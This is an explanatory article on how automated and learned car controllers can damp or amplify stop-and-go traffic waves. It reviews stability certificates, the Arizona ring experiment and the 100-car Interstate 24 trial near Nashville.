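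Automated cars that keep shorter headways use road space best when they follow one another, and mixing them with human drivers wastes some of it. In the theory behind the study, automated cars and human drivers each need a minimum share of the road to travel as fast as they would in fully mixed traffic. If the two shares add up to less than the whole road, the groups can separate, divide the remainder and both go faster. For example, if one group needs 50 per cent of the road and the other 40 per cent, 10 per cent is left to divide. If nothing is left over, separating cannot help both groups.

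In this experiment, the learned cars controlled only when they changed lanes, not how closely they followed the car ahead. A car that moves to a faster lane benefits immediately, and the gain to others is a by-product. Damping a wave, however, mostly benefits the drivers behind. In a single lane on an open road, those drivers can't benefit the car in return, so a reward based only on its own speed gives it little incentive to damp waves. On a ring, the disturbance comes back to the car that passed it on, so such a reward may be enough. The lane-change result is therefore not evidence that cars rewarded only for their own speed would prevent phantom jams.

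### Copying human drivers

A policy trained to imitate human drivers may amplify swings as they do. A fleet that perfectly copied the typical human driver with a delay would enlarge an 11-second swing by the same 3 per cent per car.

An imperfect copy of recorded driving could damp traffic waves better or worse than the original. Engineers normally judge imitation by how closely each predicted acceleration, speed or position matches the recording, a measure that would hardly distinguish the two outcomes. A policy that passes on 98 per cent of a speed swing might match the recording almost as well as one that passes on 103 per cent, although only the second amplifies the swing. The stable and unstable models of the 2015 electric car matched its recorded driving almost equally well at its longest gap setting.

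The effect of imitation also depends on why human traffic forms waves. A network trained to minimise the average squared error learns the average response to each situation, so drivers' random errors mostly cancel out. If those errors are the main cause of waves, a fleet of imitators could drive more smoothly than the people they copy. If drivers systematically respond too strongly or too late, the network learns that response and the waves remain.

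Engineers could penalize a controller during training for amplifying traffic waves. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) applies such a penalty to a network that predicts the movements of a line of vehicles, because developers of such networks usually check string stability only after training, if at all. Although this network only predicts trajectories, a similar penalty could be used to train an imitation policy to drive. The policy would then have to depart from human driving wherever human driving amplifies waves.

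The same problem arises when one network learns from another, as in Tesla's software for its older cars. Unless someone measures amplification separately, the copy will probably amplify disturbances about as much as the original does.

### The same policy in every car

Human drivers differ, but thousands of automated cars may run the same learned controller. In a line of identical cars, each one amplifies the same frequencies most, so the growth compounds from car to car. Suppose one type of car multiplies speed swings with a 10-second period by 1.05 and those with a 30-second period by 0.95, and a second type does the reverse. Fifty cars of either type would make one of these swings about 11 times larger. If the two types alternated, neither swing would grow, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

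Variety does not always help, because a few aggressive drivers can destabilise otherwise stable traffic and differences in headway can also cause problems. Theodosis and colleagues found that, with their hand-written controller, gap errors do not grow from one car to the next as long as no car keeps a longer headway than the one ahead. Cars that all keep the same headway always meet this condition, but a mixed line may not. A fleet can still share software without being completely uniform, since Kumar and colleagues' network takes the headway as an input and can drive different cars at different distances.

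The main advantage of a uniform fleet is that engineers have only one controller to check and, if they find a fault, one to correct. But an update that makes amplification slightly worse also reaches every car at once, so engineers need to repeat the check for every update that changes how the cars follow other vehicles.

### Why a tangent can mislead

The simplest check is to calculate the three coefficients of the string-stability test from the network's responses near uniform flow. If the manufacturer keeps the network secret, an outsider has to estimate the coefficients from the car's movements. *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommended approximating the secret system with a conventional model or another network and then simulating the result.

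Both approaches can go wrong because the tangent approximates a network's response only near the point where it touches the response curve. An engineer can see from the formula of a hand-written rule where the curve becomes steeper, but a network's response may change sharply between two traffic states without anyone intending it.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, tested a policy whose response changed in this way. They simulated a line of automated and human-driven cars, imposed regular speed swings with a period of 15 seconds, and measured the largest amplification between any two neighbours:

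| Controller | Swing of 4 m/s | Swing of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Policy from an earlier stability method | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Policy with the new certificate | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

A linear system would amplify swings of both sizes by the same factor. The original policy appeared to pass the swing on almost unchanged in the gentler test, but in the larger one a car's swing was more than four times that of the car ahead. The larger test swing was not extreme, as it requires a peak acceleration of only about 3 m/s². The original policy came from Zhou, Yan and Yang's work on protecting human drivers behind an automated car, so a controller developed with safety in mind can still amplify larger swings.

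### A certificate for the whole line

To rule out such surprises, Zhou, Wu and colleagues train a second network alongside the controller. It gives each car a score that is zero when the car has its steady speed and gap, and rises as the car departs from them. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function. The certificate consists of these scores and a proof that they obey the following rule:

next score of a car ≤ weighted sum of the present scores of that car and its neighbours + effect of outside disturbances

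The weights for each car must add up to less than 1. Suppose a car's own score has a weight of 0.5 and the score of the car ahead has a weight of 0.4. If no car in the line scores more than 10 now, none can score more than 9 at the next step. If outside disturbances add at most 1 to each score at each step, no score can rise above 10, however many cars are in the line, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

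The guarantee is that the largest disturbance, measured by a score that combines speed and gap, cannot keep growing as the line of cars gets longer. This does not ensure an amplification below 1, because a car's speed alone could still swing slightly more than that of the car ahead. Zhou, Wu and colleagues therefore measured the amplification of speed separately in the tests above.

The certificate comes from repeated training and checking. Training adjusts the score, the weights and the controller until the rule holds on a set of sample states, while keeping the controller close to the original policy. A verification program then searches the whole permitted range of states for any that break the rule. If it finds one, that state and 20 similar ones are added to the training data, and training resumes. The process ends when the program proves that none remain, which took two rounds for the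 line of cars.

The proof applies to a model of the cars' motion, which is itself a network fitted to data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues compare the model with the true motion at points on a grid and estimate how far the error could grow between them. The scores must then fall by an extra margin that covers the largest possible error. A finer grid makes the margin smaller but takes more computation. A grid with 100 values for each of five quantities has ten billion points.

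The method scales to long lines of cars because cars with the same controller and the same kinds of neighbours can share a certificate, so the program has to check only one of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues retrained and verified lines of 10 and 50 cars in about 18 minutes each. Without shared certificates, 10 cars took about 30 minutes, and the run with 50 cars had not finished after four hours. When a car is added at the back, the program has to check only that car's response to the car ahead, because cars in this model don't react to those behind them.

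The result depends on several assumptions:

- All speeds, gaps and disturbances stay within the range that the program searched.
- The engineers know in advance how abruptly the true motion of the cars can change.
- The cars carry out commands at once.

The second assumption is hard to justify for human drivers. In the simulations they followed a car-following formula, but a real driver may brake suddenly for reasons no model includes. The third assumption leaves out the delays that make short headways unstable in real cars. An engineer could include slow brakes in the model, but would then have to repeat the training and the proof.

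A hand-written controller can be much easier to certify. Theodosis and colleagues, for example, proved mathematically that theirs is string stable. A learned controller is worth the extra effort only if it does something a hand-written one cannot, such as saving fuel in traffic that is hard to describe with equations.

### Limiting the learned part

Giving the network less influence also makes a proof manageable. Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, start with a conventional controller that is string stable by itself. A second component estimates and compensates for disturbances and differences between the real car and its model. The network corrects only the errors that remain.

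One method limits the network's gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size, both measured over the whole journey. After training, it replaces the network's parameters with the nearest ones that satisfy this limit, so the limit holds regardless of how well the training went.

A limit is necessary because the correction changes the car's motion, which then changes the network's input. If the car's motion responds to a correction with a gain of 2 and the network responds to that motion with a gain of 0.3, the effect is multiplied by 0.6 each time it goes round the loop. The total effect is then at most 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the first. If the product of the gains were 1 or more, this sum would grow without bound. Delgado and colleagues require the product to be below 1 for each car, and a similar, stricter condition for the whole line. The effect of disturbances on each car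 then has a bound that does not depend on the car's place in the line.

The proof assumes that the engine and brakes carry out every command exactly, however large or sudden. Delgado and colleagues state that they neglect the physical limits of the engine and brakes, and that the guarantee does not cover a car that reaches them. A car may well reach them in a strong stop-and-go wave. The controller also needs the car ahead to send its acceleration and control signal by radio.

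Delgado and colleagues tested the design on a track with three small vehicles, a leader and two followers, modelled with a mass of 4 kilograms each. The network had only one memory value and two nonlinear units. It changed the typical errors (root mean square) as follows:

| Error | Conventional controller | With learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed, first follower | 0.063 m/s | 0.043 m/s |
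| Relative speed, second follower | 0.056 m/s | 0.040 m/s |
| Gap, first follower | 0.217 m | 0.128 m |
| Gap, second follower | 0.136 m | 0.119 m |

The network's learned correction reduced every error, but it did not make errors shrink faster from one vehicle to the next. The second follower's gap error was 37 per cent smaller than the first's with the conventional controller, but only 7 per cent smaller with the correction. This compares only one pair of followers, and a much longer line would be needed to show how disturbances travel.

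### No physical ring of certified cars

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with many learned, individually certified cars on a physical ring. The ring experiments with learned controllers described here were all simulations. Zhou, Wu and colleagues certified up to 50 simulated cars in a line, and used a ring only to illustrate which cars can share a certificate. Delgado and colleagues used real vehicles, but only two were followers, and their proof starts from a leader, which a ring does not have. The 100-car highway trial took place on an open road among ordinary drivers.

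The certificates in these two studies also cover stability but not collisions, so each car in such an experiment would need a separate safety proof. The number of cars would matter too, because a small ring can be stable when a larger ring of the same cars is not.

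## Damping waves with a few automated cars

Wu and colleagues removed the waves on a simulated ring road by giving one of the 22 cars a learned controller. American researchers had already tried this with real cars and hand-written rules in 2016, when they repeated the Japanese circuit experiment in Arizona with one automated car in the ring. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) report in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* that this car greatly weakened the waves the other drivers made. In 2022, many of the same researchers tested the idea on a busy freeway with 100 cars.

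### One automated car on a 260-metre ring

The circular lane was 260 metres long, a little longer than the Japanese one because American cars are larger. Runs A and B had 21 cars and run C had 22, so the automated car made up just under 5 per cent of the traffic. A person always steered it, and the software controlled only its speed. University employees drove the other cars. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and a device in each one recorded fuel use. At the start of each run, the automated car's driver drove like everyone else. Once a wave had formed, the researchers let it continue for at least 45 seconds before trying to damp it.

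The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic, without tailgating, but to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. This was meant to keep these drivers from smoothing the waves themselves. It makes it clearer that the automated car did the smoothing, but the results apply to drivers who close gaps eagerly. More relaxed drivers might make weaker waves, leaving less for the automated car to smooth. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli 2023), a review by a member of the team, omits this instruction and describes the drivers as told only to keep a safe distance.

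### FollowerStopper and the saturated controller

The controller in run A, called FollowerStopper, holds a set speed and slows down only when the car gets too close to the one ahead. An observer outside the car chooses the set speed. The controller compares the gap with three limits, which are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when the car is not closing in. When it is, the limits rise by the square of the closing speed divided by 3, 2 and 1 m/s². At a closing speed of 3 m/s, they are therefore 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. If the set speed is 7.5 m/s and the car ahead is doing 4.5 m/s, the controller gives these commands:

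| Gap | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| Over 15 m | 7.5 m/s, the set speed |
| 12 m | 5.8 m/s |
| 9.75 m | 4.5 m/s, the speed of the car ahead |
| 9 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 7.5 m or less | 0 |

The car damps waves because it doesn't react to the car ahead changing speed while the gap is large enough. However, that gap can be too short to be provably safe. If both cars are driving at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), FollowerStopper keeps its set speed at any gap above 6 metres, but RSS with Hasuo's values requires 7 metres, even with a response time of 0.3 seconds.

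Run C used a proportional-integral controller, a common industrial type that corrects both the present error and the error accumulated over time. The researchers added saturation, meaning limits that take effect when the gap is very short or very long. The controller needs no observer, because it works out its own target speed:

1. It averages the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, which is about one lap.
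2. It adds up to 1 m/s to this average so that the car can catch up. It adds nothing at a gap of 7 metres or less, 0.5 m/s at 18.5 metres and the full 1 m/s at 30 metres or more.
3. It blends the result with the speed of the car ahead. At a gap of 4 metres or less, only the speed of the car ahead counts, and at 6 metres or more, only the car's own target does. These two distances can be longer when the cars' speeds differ.
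4. It moves the commanded speed towards the blend, halfway at each update when the gap is comfortable and all the way when it is short.

Both controllers aim for the average speed of the traffic. A car that drives at this speed covers the same distance in the same time as one that stops and starts, but it brakes and accelerates less.

### What happened on the ring

In run A, the researchers changed FollowerStopper's set speed several times:

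| Stage of run A | Standard deviation of speed | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking per car and km | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving, before the wave | 1.87 m/s | 18.8 litres | 1.66 | 1,809 |
| Human driving, with the wave | 3.31 m/s | 24.6 litres | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Set speed 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 18.0 litres | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Set speed 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 15.0 litres | 0.21 | 1,915 |
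| Set speed 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 14.1 litres | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Set speed 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 17.7 litres | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Set speed 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 m/s | 16.7 litres | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Human driving again | 1.44 m/s | 17.4 litres | 2.95 | 2,133 |

Stern and colleagues report that, between the wave and the best stage of control, the variation in speed fell by 80.8 per cent and fuel use by 42.5 per cent, hard braking almost disappeared, and flow rose by 14.1 per cent. Piccoli gives the threshold for hard braking as a loss of 1 m/s within a second, which is fairly mild.

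The wave returned when the automated car's set speed rose from 7.5 to 8.0 m/s. No car on a ring can stay faster than the others for long, so the automated car closed in on the car ahead and had to brake. This started a new wave, and the average speed of all the cars fell from 7.2 to 6.7 m/s. FollowerStopper therefore needs a set speed accurate to within about 0.5 m/s, and on a real road nobody knows the right speed in advance.

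The gain in flow is the least certain result. Flow was highest after the researchers switched the controller off, so something else must have raised it too, perhaps the drivers' growing practice. The variation in speed also stayed well below its earlier peak during that last stage, although Stern and colleagues report that the wave reappeared.

Run B gives a cleaner comparison between driving with and without control, and it used no automation. A trained driver tried to hold the average speed of the previous lap, which an observer calculated. At a set speed of 7.15 m/s, the standard deviation of speed fell from 2.36 to 1.19 m/s and fuel use fell from 21.8 to 17.0 litres per 100 km. When the driver went back to closing gaps, both rose nearly to their earlier levels, reaching 2.25 m/s and 21.6 litres per 100 km, which is good evidence that the steady driving had damped the wave.

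In run C, the saturated controller cut the standard deviation of speed from 3.85 to 1.74 m/s and fuel use by 28 per cent, but flow fell by 2.5 per cent, from 1,755 to 1,711 cars per hour. Before the wave formed, flow had been 2,160 cars per hour and fuel use lower than under control, so the controller did not restore the original smooth traffic. It removed the first wave, but a second one appeared and also had to be damped. The controller estimates the right speed from its own car's recent driving, so the estimate is too low if the car has just been in a jam, and the controller can add at most 1 m/s to catch up.

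All these figures come from one reported run per method, so they don't show how much the effect would vary with other drivers or on another day.

### Why one car can be enough on a ring

On a ring road, each human driver enlarges a disturbance before it reaches the automated car. If the automated car holds a constant speed, it passes none of the disturbance on, and the ring behaves like an open line of human drivers behind a steady leader. Their speeds settle one after another, provided that each driver can follow a steady car without oscillating. In the linear model, this works for any number of drivers, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that one controlled car can always stabilise a ring of human drivers.

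The difficulty is that the automated car needs room. If it holds its speed while the speed of the car ahead swings, the gap has to open and close by

size of the speed swing × period / 2π

Suppose the driver just behind the automated car causes a speed swing of 0.5 m/s with a period of 11 seconds, and each later driver enlarges it by 3 per cent, like the typical human driver with a delay. After 20 later drivers, the swing is 0.9 m/s, and the automated car's gap has to vary by 1.6 metres either way. After 100 later drivers, the swing is 9.6 m/s, and the gap has to vary by 17 metres either way. On a long enough ring, the automated car runs out of room and has to brake, which passes the wave on. Waves with longer periods can require even more room. A swing of 5 m/s with a period of one minute moves the gap by 48 metres either way.

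Drivers' random errors also make waves harder to damp. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (2024) notes that the proofs for a single automated car assume ideal, noise-free conditions. In the Hefei platoon, some drivers came to a stop even though the leader held a steady speed, the best any wave-damping car could do. A steady car removes the disturbances that reach it from ahead, but it can't prevent the drivers behind it from creating new ones.

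### Why a long road needs more of them

On an open road, string stability is the harder requirement. Each automated car must shrink a disturbance at least as much as the human drivers between it and the next automated car enlarge it. Molnár and colleagues show that if the human drivers are string unstable, traffic therefore needs some minimum share of automated cars to become string stable.

The following calculation gives an idea of the cost. It uses the same 11-second swing and growth of 3 per cent per driver, and it assumes that the automated car keeps its time headway exactly and uses no radio messages:

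| Human drivers per automated car | Growth of the swing through them | Most the automated car may pass on | Time headway it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 times | 48% | 3.2 s |
| 50 | 4.4 times | 23% | 7.5 s |
| 100 | 19 times | 5% | 34 s |

A headway of 34 seconds is a gap of 280 metres even at 30 km/h, which no driver would accept on a busy road. With 25 human drivers per automated car, the required headway is long but possible. A car that also responds to the vehicles behind it, as in the safety-critical design of Yu and colleagues, might need a shorter headway.

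A small ring does not need such a strict test. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore proposes requiring only that no disturbance on the ring grows over time, which allows a wider range of controllers. A controller that meets this requirement may still fail on a freeway, so the success in Arizona did not show whether a few cars could calm real traffic.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

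The freeway trial took place during the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. CIRCLES, a consortium of universities, ran it with help from Nissan, General Motors and Toyota. According to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025), it was the largest experiment to date in controlling traffic with moving vehicles. The cars were ordinary Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s, and more than 150 trained drivers took turns driving them. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet covered 22,752 miles (36,616 km) in a combined 1,022 hours. The added electronics cost less than 3 per cent of each car's retail price.

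*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two layers of control. A central server, the Speed Planner, sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car used that target and the car's own measurements to decide how to drive. The server was meant to find the speed at which traffic would flow smoothly, which an outside observer had worked out in Arizona.

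The server's main source was a commercial traffic service that averages speeds over stretches of about half a mile (800 metres). Its data were usually about three minutes old. A wave moving backward at 20 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, so the data showed it more than one stretch away from its true position. The Speed Planner corrected for the delay and added speed reports that the trial cars sent every second.

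The software could send acceleration commands to the Toyotas, but in the Nissans and Cadillacs it could only change the speed and gap settings of the built-in ACC. This left the manufacturer's own system in charge of the distance to the car ahead, which was convenient for safety but not necessarily good for smoothness, because all seven ACC cars that Gunter and colleagues tested were string unstable when following another car. However, an ACC car holds its set speed when no slower car is close ahead, so the software could damp a wave by setting that speed low enough.

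The team tried many controllers, some hand-written and some learned. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the ones trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers could switch controllers based on the previous day's test, which helped them improve the controllers quickly. Nineteen versions of the software ran on ten or more cars at some point during the week, and six ran on 50 or more, so an average over the whole week would mix the effects of many different controllers.

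### How many cars were in control

At most 58 of the 100 cars were controlling traffic towards Nashville at the same time. Some of the others were parked, driving away from the city or turning round. On the Friday morning, one of the controlling cars passed a given point every 22 seconds on average. Total flow was 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles per hour, so Nice and colleagues put the fleet's share at 2.0 to 2.7 per cent of all traffic, or 2.7 to 3.6 per cent in the three lanes it used.

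Vanderbilt University's project summary, *CIRCLES*, instead gives about 5 per cent. The lower figures are more convincing because Nice and colleagues show how they arrived at them. Those figures correspond to between 27 and 36 other vehicles for each controlled one in the three lanes. By the calculation above, the controlled cars would have needed headways of roughly 3.5 to 5 seconds to cancel the growth of an 11-second swing.

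The Vanderbilt summary also states that the trial demonstrated that a small number of automated cars can smooth waves. Nice and colleagues evaluate whether the equipment worked on a large fleet, but explicitly not whether the control algorithms were effective. In February 2023, Piccoli wrote that preliminary evidence showed a significant impact but that the team was still analysing the data. CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)* says that smoother traffic could provide energy savings of at least 10 per cent, but this figure is not a measurement from the trial.

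To measure the effect of the whole fleet, researchers have to know how traffic would have moved without it, which is hard to estimate because rush hours differ from day to day. Later recordings from the same road can help by showing how much waves vary on ordinary mornings, though road conditions may have changed since 2022. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) generates more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of weekday traffic from May to July 2024.

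### One Toyota and one wave

The effect of one car is easier to isolate, because cameras along the road recorded the vehicles ahead of it and behind it. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed a Toyota that drove through a wave in the third of four lanes on 16 November. Its controller was hand-written. It calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

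- The safety module kept the car below the highest speed from which it could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible.
- The target module steered its speed towards the Speed Planner's target or, without one, towards the recent average speed of the car ahead.
- The anticipation module chose the gentlest braking that would still be enough if the car ahead kept slowing down at its present rate until it stopped.

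The highest safe speed was

√(2b (h − s₀ + u²/(2c)))

where b and c are the maximum braking of the Toyota and of the car ahead, h is the gap, u is the speed of the car ahead and s₀ is a fixed safety distance. This is the RSS formula with a response time of zero and an extra s₀ of space, and its proof likewise does not cover dangerous cut-ins. The driver was a further layer of protection. The controller worked only while the car's ACC was on, and it could switch off after a close cut-in or very hard braking ahead, which left the driver to restore the gap.

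To measure smoothing, Hayat and colleagues compared the variance of speed, which is the square of the standard deviation, behind the Toyota and ahead of it. Among cars up to 400 metres behind, it was 9.4 m²/s², against 19.6 among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead. The reduction of 52 per cent in variance corresponds to a reduction of about 31 per cent in the standard deviation, compared with 81 per cent in the best stage in Arizona. The effect faded further back:

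| Cars included behind the Toyota | Variance compared with cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car, as expected from the theory. If each car damps them for about 600 metres, a fleet needs another car in the same lane at least every 600 metres to keep traffic smooth.

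The same wave continued in the first lane, which had no automated car, so it had not died out in every lane. But Hayat and colleagues report the variance for only one wave and one car. Waves on this freeway split and merge on their own, so some of the difference between the cars ahead and those behind could be due to chance. The Toyota also could not remove the most congested part of the wave and had to slow down when it got there.

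### A learned controller that counts the cars behind

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the same freeway in simulation. A lead car repeated movements recorded on Interstate 24, and behind it drove one learned car and 24 simulated human drivers. The human drivers used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that amplifies waves below 18 m/s (65 km/h). The reward depended on the average fuel use of the 25 cars behind the leader, whereas Kumar and colleagues had trained their car with no one behind it. It also penalized strong acceleration and long or dangerous gaps.

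The policy received the automated car's recent speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it, and the Speed Planner's targets for points up to a kilometre down the road. Two fixed rules could override the policy. One made the car accelerate if the gap exceeded 120 metres or a headway of 6 seconds, whichever was longer. The other, a failsafe, made it brake at 3 m/s² if a collision was less than 6 seconds away. The collision calculation overstated the car's own speed as a precaution.

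The failsafe alone does not guarantee each vehicle's safety. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it allows a gap of 30 metres behind a car at the same speed. If that car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop within 56 metres. The learned car, braking at 3 m/s², would need 150 metres to stop but have only 86. Lichtlé and colleagues add a separate safety layer when they put the controller in a real car.

They tested it on six other recordings with 200 simulated vehicles, of which 4 per cent had the learned controller. The table gives the increase in distance travelled per unit of fuel, compared with simulated human drivers only:

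| Recording | Single lane | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% |

The gains were largest where there were the most waves to remove. With 10 per cent of cars using the learned controller and no lane changes, the gain on recording 6 rose to 29 per cent. Without the Speed Planner, the single-lane gain on that recording fell only from 20 to 17 per cent. These results depend on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones, and the study assumed a flat road.

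### Drivers who move into the gap

A car that damps waves opens a gap ahead of it and then lets the gap shrink. On a freeway, other drivers can move into that gap, which takes up the room the car needs and may force it to brake and start a new disturbance. In the simulations, lane changes halved the gain on recording 5 and cut it by almost a quarter on recording 6, but on the two smoothest recordings the gain was larger with lane changes.

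Lane changes also make better use of the road. Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing longer gaps saved more fuel but reduced flow, and that flow was highest when other drivers could fill the gaps. On recording 6, with lane changes and 4 per cent of cars using the learned controller, flow fell by 5 per cent. Stern and colleagues had anticipated the problem of large gaps and pointed out that FollowerStopper left none once it had damped the waves, though they could test it only on a single lane.

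Long gaps can also exceed the range of the car's own sensors. Lee and colleagues put that range at about 80 to 100 metres, so a car allowed a gap of 120 metres can stop detecting the one ahead. Hayat and colleagues encountered this problem several times during the trial, along with signal losses of the kind that hills and bends can cause. A controller that keeps using the last speed it measured may then drive too slowly, fall further back and never detect the car ahead again. To correct this, they made the assumed gap grow gradually until the car caught up.

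### Who pays for smooth driving

The people in a wave-damping car get some of the benefit, since their car brakes less and uses less fuel, but most of it goes to others. If one car in 25 damps waves and all 25 save the same amount of fuel, the wave-damping car's owner receives a twenty-fifth of the saving. Car buyers have little reason to pay for other drivers' savings, and would do even better to drive behind someone else's wave-damping car. Lee and colleagues observe that commercial systems focus on safety and driver comfort, not traffic efficiency.

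Drivers who cut in cause little delay. In a lane that carries 1,800 cars an hour, each car that moves in ahead delays the driver behind it by about 2 seconds, so 30 of them on one journey would add a minute. The annoyance may matter more, because a driver who repeatedly sees others take the space ahead may choose a shorter gap or switch the system off. Impatient drivers behind may also overtake. The Nashville trial is weak evidence on whether ordinary owners would accept such a system, because its drivers had been trained to take part in an experiment.

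Fleets could avoid part of this problem. Piccoli suggests using buses and taxis, or recruiting commuters. A company with many cars on the same road would also gain more from smoothing traffic, because some of the cars behind would be its own. Regulators could instead require every new ACC system to be string stable, as Ciuffo and colleagues propose, so that no buyer would have to volunteer. This rule would stop ACC cars from amplifying waves, but it would not require them to leave the extra room needed to cancel the waves that human drivers make.

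Damping may also delay drivers further back if it reduces flow. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour arrive in a lane for two hours, and damping reduces the number that get through by 5 per cent. By the end, 180 cars are waiting, and the last is delayed by about six minutes. Those drivers would lose time while others save fuel, so a road authority would have to decide how much flow to give up before it encouraged cars to drive this way.
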